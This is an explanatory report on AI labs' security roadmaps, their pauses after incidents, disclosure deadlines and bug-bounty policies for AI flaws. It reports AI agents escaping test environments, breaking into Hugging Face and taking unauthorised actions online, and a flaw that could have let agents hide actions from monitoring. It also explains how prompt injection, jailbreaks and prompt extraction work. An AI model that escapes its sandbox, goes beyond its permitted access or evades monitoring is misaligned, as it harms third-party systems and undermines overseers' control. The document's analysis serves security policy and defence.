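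This explanation fits what Anthropic was doing at the time, because it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April. There is no public sign that it diverted the resources to a product launch. However, the postponed project was the one most relevant to the attackers that the current defences are least likely to stop, since RAND's highest security level, SL5, includes a completely isolated network.

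In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project's goal. It had drawn up the list and gone beyond the first phase by building working prototypes to measure how much the restrictions would slow its staff. However, it had not focused on the physical controls in the project's description. It now planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so it seems to have become less sceptical since May.

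The other project addressed the danger that an intruder might secretly alter a model after training. Anthropic promised to prototype a method for proving which set of weights had produced an output, also by 30 September. It reported that it had built the prototype and was using it on live traffic. It renamed the work from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now wanted high assurance by any suitable method. The broader goal may be sensible engineering, but it also makes success easier to claim. Outsiders can't judge how reliable the prototype is from Anthropic's few sentences about it.

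The company's goals outside security show how much discretion it has when it grades itself. It completed a goal on automated attacks against its own misuse filters about three months early and published the result, in which its system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired a goal on aligning its models with its published principles and acknowledged that some of the promised testing had been less extensive than intended.

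The most important security goal for model weights is not due until July 2027, by which time Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of its long list of improvements. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, which makes the goal more demanding. However, Anthropic could still achieve a "strong majority" while omitting some of the hardest items.

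### OpenAI stops work on Astra

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability for Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*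 (2026) also attributed the pause to the Critical designation.

The pause slowed OpenAI's work on Astra. Eleven days later, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and described its safeguards as sufficient for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was delayed by some weeks.

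OpenAI had also stopped other work before it reached its conclusion about Astra. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

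### Anthropic's pauses and its move of 150 engineers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. An outside testing company had left an internet connection open by mistake. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test.

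According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company responded by pausing outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own. It also suspended reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, and moved its riskiest tests to better-isolated systems. By the end of August it had resumed evaluations and most of the training, though some environments remained closed until staff could review them.

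Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of the effort it had begun in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents, and not a response to them. It had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

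This is unusually direct evidence of a company putting security ahead of products. The effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. The roadmap may have helped, because the effort served its goal of broad security improvements. But Anthropic does not credit the roadmap. It says a valuable model had made it a bigger target, and a company with no public goals would have had the same reason to act. The effort also did little to address the weakness that mattered in July, since Anthropic had not extended real-time monitoring to most evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

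### A promise, an incident or fear of regulation?

The pause of 7 August is the best evidence that an earlier promise changed what a developer did. OpenAI wrote the rule before any model had reached the Critical level. It acted within a day of finding that Astra might have reached it, without waiting for confirmation, which took more than three weeks. The break-in at Hugging Face alone does not explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, because Astra had played no part in it.

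Even so, OpenAI might have taken similar steps without the promise, though perhaps more slowly or only before the release. It was already tightening its security after the break-in, and any company in that position would have had reason to be careful with a stronger model. The framework's more certain contribution was to set the threshold in advance and require safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the same rule may not bind the company next time.

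The break-in better explains the training pause that began in July. OpenAI stopped the riskiest work immediately afterward, before it had its August results for Astra. It also argued that its new safeguards had to go beyond the existing framework, which suggests the old promise had not required all of them.

Anthropic's pauses also look like a response to incidents, including one at another company. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that its earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that it had begun its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor the roadmap had prompted the company to look for them, and in its August account, it does not describe the pauses as required by its policy.

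It is harder to tell whether fear of regulation influenced the companies. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill while OpenAI was restricting Astra. Casar first wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, three days after the Astra pause and several weeks after OpenAI's first stoppage. His letter can't have caused either of them, but the companies could have expected a political reaction as soon as the incidents became public. A company would pause and then publicise the pause whether it was trying to prevent another break-in or a new law. We would need records of internal discussions from July and August to distinguish these motives.

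The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Anthropic restarted outside evaluations and most of the paused training while it was still planning an independent review by METR. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and it added tests for it.

In September OpenAI had to stop again. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environments and found new flaws, which OpenAI fixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's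 internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

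## Do public disclosure deadlines make companies patch faster?

Disclosure deadlines probably do make software companies patch faster, although most of the evidence comes from an organisation that sets them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives each vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) a set time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Vendors have met the deadline for nearly all the flaws it reported. They can't postpone the deadline the way Anthropic could postpone its own roadmap goals, because Project Zero sets it. But a deadline can only speed up work that a team has enough people to do. AI models now find flaws faster than many teams can repair them, and in November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines.

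### From a private report to an installed patch

Security researchers have long disagreed about whom to tell when they find a flaw. Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) described two approaches in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*. Some researchers told the vendor privately and published the details once it had dealt with the problem, however long that took. Others practised "full disclosure" and told the vendor and the public at the same time. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the vendor hears first but has only a limited time to act before the details are published.

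Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* log lists, for example, a macOS flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Apple receives a technical description in private, checks that the flaw is real, then writes, tests and releases a patch. Meanwhile, the public learns only the vendor, the product and the deadline, under a practice that Willis (2025) introduced as a trial. If Apple has not released a patch by the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details.

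A fix protects users only after they install it, and it can take weeks to reach them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that an attacker could exploit remotely without logging in. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux to users, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Even in Firefox, a browser that updates automatically, the median fix Anthropic studied took 19 days to reach a release.

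Attackers can exploit a flaw before users install the patch, because comparing the old code with the new reveals where the flaw was. According to The Decoder, a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to be exploited. Anthropic's researchers now estimate that one person with an AI model could turn a month's patches into working attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. A vendor can therefore meet its disclosure deadline and still leave many users exposed.

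### Why a deadline works without a fine

A vendor that ignores a secret flaw saves the cost of repairing it, while its users carry most of the risk. Delay does the vendor little harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too. Delay hurts the vendor more once the details are public, because customers ask when the patch is coming, attackers know where to look, and any victim can point out that the vendor had months of warning. With a disclosure deadline, the vendor knows from the start when the details will be published.

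Leaks can also bring releases forward, but without the warning that a deadline gives. Hackaday reports that on 17 November 2026 the research firm Calif said it was publishing a serious flaw in Java early because the details had leaked. Oracle and OpenJDK, which maintain Java, released fixes that afternoon. A leak the month before had forced the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, to release early too. The Java fix was presumably ready, or nearly so, when the news broke, so the case is good evidence that publicity can speed up a release, but not that it makes engineers write patches faster.

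The threat to publish also has to be credible. By its own count, updated to July 2025, Google's Project Zero (2019) extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws. Anthropic has been less strict. In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that ten unpublished flaws had passed the company's 90-day window and that 168 more soon would. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished after their deadline and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

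Anthropic's policy allowed extensions and exceptions, so not every late publication broke it. Publishing late may also have been better for the maintainers and their users. But the finder's promise to publish is also a commitment without a fine, and a maintainer who has seen several deadlines pass without publication has less reason to patch quickly before the next one.

### What Project Zero's record shows

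For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to make a flaw public. Project Zero says many fixes took over six months and some never came. The record looks much better under deadlines. By 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so it reports that vendors fixed 95.5% "under deadline".

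That phrase covers some late patches, because in February 2015 Project Zero introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. The table shows what happened to the flaws Project Zero has reported since then.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor released a patch within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor released a patch in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
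| Project Zero published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

Patching during the grace period is some of the best evidence that vendors time their work to the deadline. On day 90, 298 flaws still had no patch, and vendors fixed 238 of them (80%) in the next two weeks. They had fixed 84.5% of the flaws in the first 90 days, which at a steady rate means fixing about a quarter of the remaining flaws every two weeks. The share they fixed in the grace period, when publication was imminent, was more than three times as high. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because patches take time to write and many vendors release updates monthly, but it is hard to explain if vendors were ignoring the deadline.

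Comparisons over time are less convincing. Google (2015) wrote that "deadlines appear to be working", noting that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 repaired flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. But the second figure excludes flaws that vendors had not yet fixed when Google counted in February, so any flaw reported from December onwards could be included only if the vendor had fixed it in under 90 days. Part of the improvement therefore comes from counting too early. Over the next decade, the share of flaws fixed within a strict 90 days stayed at about 85%, although the two samples differ slightly.

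A falling average time to fix would have a similar problem. Suppose a browser maker always needs 30 days and a phone maker always needs 90. If half the reports go to each, the average is 60 days. If three-quarters go to the browser maker the next year, the average falls to 45, even though neither company has become faster. Vendors might also improve for reasons unrelated to a deadline, such as hiring more engineers or automating their testing.

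In one example, Project Zero avoids the problem of changing products by comparing flaws in the same product over seven years. It found that the vendor responded 40% faster. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates, which Project Zero attributes to its own disclosure policy. Both examples are consistent with deadlines speeding up patches, but Project Zero chose them itself and didn't compare them with similar flaws that had no deadline.

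A 2020 experiment by Project Zero did little to speed up patching. The team published every flaw after a full 90 days, even if the vendor had patched it much earlier, hoping that vendors would finish sooner to give their users more time to install the patch. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* quotes the team's conclusion that "we didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines". In 2021 the team therefore adopted a rule known as 90+30, which gave vendors that patched within 90 days another 30 before publication. The trial suggests that vendors respond much more to a patch deadline than to a reward for finishing early.

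Deadlines may also help some users while making others wait longer for fixes. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over reports without a deadline. If a vendor delays fixing a more dangerous flaw in order to fix one that Project Zero reported a month sooner, Project Zero's record improves but users become less safe. To measure the net benefit, researchers would have to compare similar flaws in the same product with and without deadlines, and count any fixes the vendor delayed.

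### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Silvanovich announced Project Zero's new rules in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) on 13 November. Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic's rules cover flaws it finds in other people's software, and it has a separate policy for flaws outsiders find in its own products.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
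|---|---|---|
| Deadline until now | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others, if reported on or after 1 January 2027 |
| Time for users to install a patch before full details appear | Whatever remains of the deadline | Generally 30 days after the patch, down from 45 |
| Extra time for a vendor | No grace period; rare exceptions, for example for hardware | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress; more for some hard repairs |

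Both organisations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for as long as they did. When few people could find a given flaw, a vendor often had three months to fix it before anyone else noticed. Anthropic says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing this more often. Silvanovich adds that her team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

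Under the new rules, Project Zero will publish on the due date whether or not a patch exists. It will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but it will no longer have to agree with them on what counts as a fix. This makes the deadline easier to enforce and lets both sides automate it.

The two organisations disagree about how much time users need after a patch. Under Project Zero's 30-day rule, users have 25 days to install a patch released on day 5 before the details appear, but only one day if the vendor releases it on day 29. Under Anthropic's policy, they would generally have 30 days in either case. Silvanovich argues that this kind of delay creates a "false sense of secrecy", since attackers can learn almost everything from the patch. That is plausible for a popular browser, whose patches attackers study closely, but less obvious for software that few people watch.

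Project Zero's new rule, like its 2020 trial, sets one publication date regardless of when the patch arrives. The trial gives little reason to expect that vendors will finish patches early to help their users. But the new rule will also cut the deadline to a third of its old length, which the trial did not test.

Project Zero ignores severity when setting a deadline, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. Anthropic gives less severe flaws 45 days, but according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it generally defers to the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. A maintainer who needs more time could therefore gain 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high.

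Vendors warned Project Zero that if it cut its deadline suddenly, some of them might stop trying to meet it if they had no chance of succeeding, so the team is shortening the deadline in stages. Anthropic is making the full cut at once, but under its policy the dates are targets that it has considerable room to adjust.

### How many of the flaws found by AI have been patched?

The partners that received Mythos early, under a programme called Project Glasswing, use it to look for flaws. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. The figures below are from Anthropic's public dashboard and cover flaws discovered between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

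| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. This percentage is uncertain because Anthropic may not know of every patch, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside review may not describe real flaws.

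Critics have published a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divided 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get 0.6%. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which seems to lag behind the headline count. The larger problem is that the 37,966 findings include flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers, who therefore can't fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and found that part of it relied on a misreading of the company's numbers.

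The 12% is not directly comparable with Project Zero's 95.5% either, since many of the maintainers still had time left before their deadline. An earlier count from the dashboard allows a fairer comparison. It showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May, and all of those flaws had passed the 90-day mark well before November. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have been for later reports.

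This is a poor result for a 90-day deadline. Anthropic's reluctance to publish may be one reason, and the mix of software is another. Project Zero sends many of its reports to large companies such as Apple, while the dashboard covers 680 open-source projects, some of which depend on volunteers. The dashboard leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

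Some organisations with paid security staff have fixed many flaws quickly. According to *Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a second-hand account, Mozilla said a single version of Firefox contained fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos. The account doesn't give the total number of flaws found, so we can't calculate the share Mozilla fixed. Hackaday reports that Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes in its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

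### When a team receives more flaws than it can fix

Suppose a small team can fix 10 flaws a month but receives reports of 30, all real and equally hard to fix. After a year, it has received 360 reports and fixed 120 flaws. If the team fixes flaws in the order they are reported, it first misses a 30-day deadline after about a month and a half, and a 90-day deadline after about four and a half months. The longer deadline delays the first miss by three months, but the backlog grows just as fast.

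From then on, if the team keeps working in order, every patch will arrive after the flaw is public. It could instead set aside the published flaws and work only on those still secret, patching 10 a month on time while the finder publishes the other 20. Longer hours may help a little, but if the deadline pushes the team to fix 15 flaws a month, the finder still publishes the other 15 without a patch.

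Now suppose a company also fixes 10 flaws a month, but only because it has assigned most of its engineers to new features. It could fix all 30 if it moved some of them to repairs. A deadline could triple this company's repairs by giving it a reason to do so. At the small team, the same deadline would mostly lead to the publication of unfixed flaws.

Many open-source projects resemble the small team. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software, according to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give people a rest. It followed the example of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. After Project Zero's announcement, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up" (ITPro, *Companies will be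 given 30-day patch deadlines*).

Checking bad reports takes up the same limited time. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to open-source projects. If the small team's 30 reports were equally unreliable, about 13 would describe real vulnerabilities, but someone would have to check all 30 to find them. However, Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

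Silvanovich told critics that volunteer projects took less than 30 days to fix every flaw her team, Project Zero, reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. Volunteers can evidently meet a short deadline for her team's reports. But Project Zero prepares its reports carefully and is only one of many sources, so this doesn't show that a project could handle 30 reports a month from several finders. The volunteers may also have met the deadline by postponing other work.

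A rushed team may also ship a poor patch. Project Zero reports several cases where a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw, even under the 90-day rule. It often suggests or reviews patches to prevent this. It is unclear whether shorter deadlines lead to more bad patches. Vendors and finders could help answer this by publishing how often they have to reopen a repaired flaw.

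Supporters of short deadlines reply that waiting isn't safe either, because attackers have the same kinds of tools. Some independent support comes from the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. They have seen "a number of cases" in which a different researcher later found a flaw that AI had already identified, and they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. But neither Anthropic nor Silvanovich reports how often flaws are rediscovered, and the best deadline length depends heavily on that.

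Each month, the small team has 20 flaws it can't fix. If attackers would have found only 2 of them before a patch was ready, publishing all 20 reveals 18 more, but if they would have found 18 anyway, it reveals only 2 more. Either way, users learn about all 20 and can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. Frequent rediscovery by attackers is therefore a good argument for publishing sooner, but it doesn't give the team any more time to write patches.

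AI has weakened Project Zero's earlier argument that publishing an unpatched flaw does little harm. Project Zero reasoned that such cases were rare and that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took considerable skill and money. But overloaded teams will miss more deadlines, and Hackaday reports that an OpenAI system built 948 working attacks on Linux in October for roughly $1,279 each. These attacks require the intruder to have some access to the computer already, but they show how cheap the work has become. Although AI's speed can be used to justify shorter deadlines, AI also makes missing one more dangerous.

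More repair capacity would help whichever side is right. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the Lightwell project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Lightwell had repaired over 400 flaws in Java software since June, though the article doesn't include the number it had received.

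Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. If it sent the small team only 10 of its 30 flaws each month, the team could meet every deadline. But the other 20 would remain unpatched, and neither the team nor its users would know about them. Anthropic already has such a backlog. Outside firms have judged as real up to 4,147 flaws that it has not reported. Some are duplicates of flaws that others already reported, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

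## How do AI developers handle flaws reported in their own products?

AI developers fix ordinary software bugs that outsiders report, sometimes within weeks. They promise much less about flaws in the models themselves, and most of the largest developers won't normally pay someone for showing that a user can get a chatbot to break its rules. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw, although from January 2027 it will generally give makers of other software 30 or 45 days to fix flaws in their products.

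### Which flaws can a developer patch?

In late December 2024 the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found that Meta's AI assistant could show him other people's prompts and the answers, because Meta's servers did not properly check whether he was allowed to see them. He reported the flaw, and Meta released a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*. Dataconomy's *Meta paid a $10,000 bounty for a major AI privacy flaw* (2025) reported that July that Meta said it had found no evidence of abuse. The flaw was an ordinary software bug, so an engineer could add the missing check and repeat the request to confirm that it now failed. The fix was on Meta's servers, so users had nothing to install.

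Prompt injection is harder to repair because there is no single line of code to correct. An agent that reads a web page for its user receives both the user's instructions and the page as text, and the model's training largely determines which it follows. The developer can train the model to resist hostile text, making an attack less likely to work. It can also change the software around the model to limit the harm from a successful attack, for example by requiring the user's permission before the agent sends a file. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) mention in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that the programming tool Cursor patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. A patch like this can prevent harm even if the model still sometimes follows hostile text.

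Other flaws lie entirely in what the model has learned. A jailbreak is a request worded so that it gets around the model's rules, and a hallucination is a false statement the model generates. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a new wording may get past both. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's 2024 account of its reward programme, says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. Google also found that a problem can disappear and come back as the model's training changes.

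Lowering an attack's success rate can achieve less than it seems to, because attackers can try repeatedly. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of an injection that works 8% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten of them has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). A defence that cuts the success rate to 1% lowers this to about 10%, but the attacker can reach 63% by trying a hundred times. The defence is therefore much more useful if the developer can also detect and stop repeated attempts, which is difficult when the hostile text is on a public web page that many people's agents read.

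### What will developers pay for?

Several developers reward reports of prompt injection that can harm someone other than the attacker, and most send jailbreak reports elsewhere. The table draws on the rules of OpenAI (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google's entry comes from Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*, and Microsoft's amounts come from ITPro's *Microsoft is increasing payouts for its Copilot bug bounty program*.

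| Developer | What can earn a reward | What the developer excludes or sends elsewhere | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hostile text that takes over a user's agent at least half the time; other plausible, material harm by agents | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional contests | Up to $25,000 in a 2026 contest |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which go to a separate address | Varies; $100 if a report only leads to a warning in the documentation |
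| Google | Attacks with a verifiable effect, such as hostile text that unlocks a smart lock | Jailbreaks and hallucinations | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Prompt injection that affects the security of other users | Harmful content; flaws in OpenAI's models, which go to OpenAI | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in its language models, including leaks of training data | Other feedback, which goes to separate channels | $500 and up |
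| xAI | Software flaws with a security impact | Prompt injection and jailbreaks, which go to a safety mailbox | $250 to $20,000 |

Microsoft has the clearest rule for grading prompt injection. It rates an injection as critical if it can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click on something first. Microsoft also investigates some kinds of harmful content but doesn't rate their severity.

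OpenAI has become more open to reports of flaws in its models. It previously held that problems with models did not suit a bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted in Piao et al.). In March 2026 it launched a separate safety bounty that covers attacks that hijack agents, if they work at least 50% of the time.

Pan objects that a 50% threshold excludes most real findings about systems whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. An injection that works 8% of the time would fall below the threshold, even though an attacker would probably succeed within ten attempts. But Google says that when its staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts. A developer could instead ask for the success rate over a fixed number of attempts, and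 base the reward on that rate and the harm an attack would do.

Developers pay for some jailbreaks that could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety without triggering its moderation. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards people who get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to block dangerous requests and answers. Both programs require researchers to apply. Each tests a particular safeguard and doesn't create a general right to have a jailbreak fixed.

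Companies disagree about what counts as a flaw. HackerOne runs programmes for many companies that reward people for reporting flaws. Its guide *AI Bug Bounty* lists leaks of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) among AI security vulnerabilities, but Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. A company could therefore fix every flaw it recognises and still leave some that others would report.

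Bounties are also a poor test of whether a company protects its model weights. Anthropic's programme excludes attacks that involve insiders, physical intrusion or tricking employees, all of which could help someone steal weights. These exclusions are sensible, since inviting strangers to bribe or deceive staff would be reckless. But a company that receives many bounty reports may still learn little about some of the attacks that matter most for its weights.

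### Can researchers report a flaw safely?

Researchers who probe a product may break its terms of use or a law against hacking. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic offers one for good-faith research, though it alone decides who has acted in good faith. Meta goes further by waiving any of its terms that conflict with permitted research. If someone else sues the researcher, Meta will also make it known that it authorised the work. A December 2024 version of the rules for Microsoft's Copilot bounty also included a safe harbour.

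xAI's reporting guidelines from February 2026 contain no such promise. They tell researchers that they take part at their own risk, and limit what a researcher could recover from the company to $200 in direct damages. OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith on its disclosure page, but leaves the detailed rules to its bounty programme.

Even a good safe harbour may not cover research on a model's behaviour. Anthropic's safe harbour protects people who look for vulnerabilities under its policy. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email, so a researcher could reasonably be unsure whether the safe harbour covers those reports.

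### Which promises have a date?

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, then evaluate the flaw "promptly" and take appropriate steps "to the extent feasible". OpenAI's disclosure page, its safety bounty announcement and xAI's guidelines include no response time. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, the current version of xAI's security page, says that the company scans its systems for vulnerabilities at least weekly and patches them according to "documented processes", but gives no deadline for patching.

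Anthropic is much more specific when it reports flaws to others. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, it aims to publish after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, with seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for them. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic gets no equivalent timeline and must not tell anyone about the flaw until they have written confirmation from the company.

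Anthropic's programme rules weaken the pressure that makes disclosure deadlines work. Project Zero can publish on a fixed day because it doesn't need a vendor's permission or money. A freelance researcher who did the same with a flaw in Anthropic's products would break the rules and could lose the reward and the safe harbour. Google is more flexible. It asks for "reasonable notice" and pays only researchers who give it time to fix the flaw, but it doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards.

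Developers have good reason not to promise the same repair deadline for every AI flaw. They can add a missing permission check in days, but they may need to retrain a model to reduce prompt injection, and nobody can promise to eliminate jailbreaks by a certain date. These differences don't explain why a company would set no deadline for ordinary bugs, which it could promise to fix within 30 days. For other flaws, it could promise to decide within 30 days what it will do.

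Users may not hear about a repair either, because a company can fix a flaw on its own servers without asking them to install anything. Anthropic offers to credit researchers in any public disclosure it makes, but doesn't promise to make one. The public reports about the flaw Hodkasia found appeared almost six months after Meta fixed it.

### What do the policies of 264 companies show?

The six developers above are better prepared for reports than most of the industry. Piao and colleagues sampled 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, including makers of models, applications and tools for building AI. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and standard security contact files for each vendor's policy, and found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% offered rewards, and the rest accepted reports without paying.

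Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers counted how often these companies accepted or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (reconstructing a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
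| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept flaws with a familiar security consequence and reject those that consist of bad answers. The numbers are small because most policies mention only some types of flaw. The most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight companies, was too little demonstrable impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and only two said they couldn't patch the flaw. The difficulty of repair is therefore only part of the explanation. Many companies also don't think these problems belong in a security programme.

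About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. This is probably because large developers with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to have a complete policy.

The study ended in August 2025, so it doesn't include Google's dedicated AI programme from that October or OpenAI's safety bounty. More importantly, Piao and colleagues studied what companies promised and did not measure how long they took to reply or repair anything. They do cite a test of how companies behaved. Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language systems that invisible characters could manipulate their products, but received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

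In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a better system for outsiders to report flaws, with a standard format, legal protection for researchers, and a way to send each report to every company it affects. Sending reports this way would help with flaws that involve more than one company. For instance, Microsoft tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, but someone using Copilot may not be able to tell which company's part of the product has failed. A shared system could deliver the report to both companies, though they would still decide whether to act on it.

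### When the repair is slow or never comes

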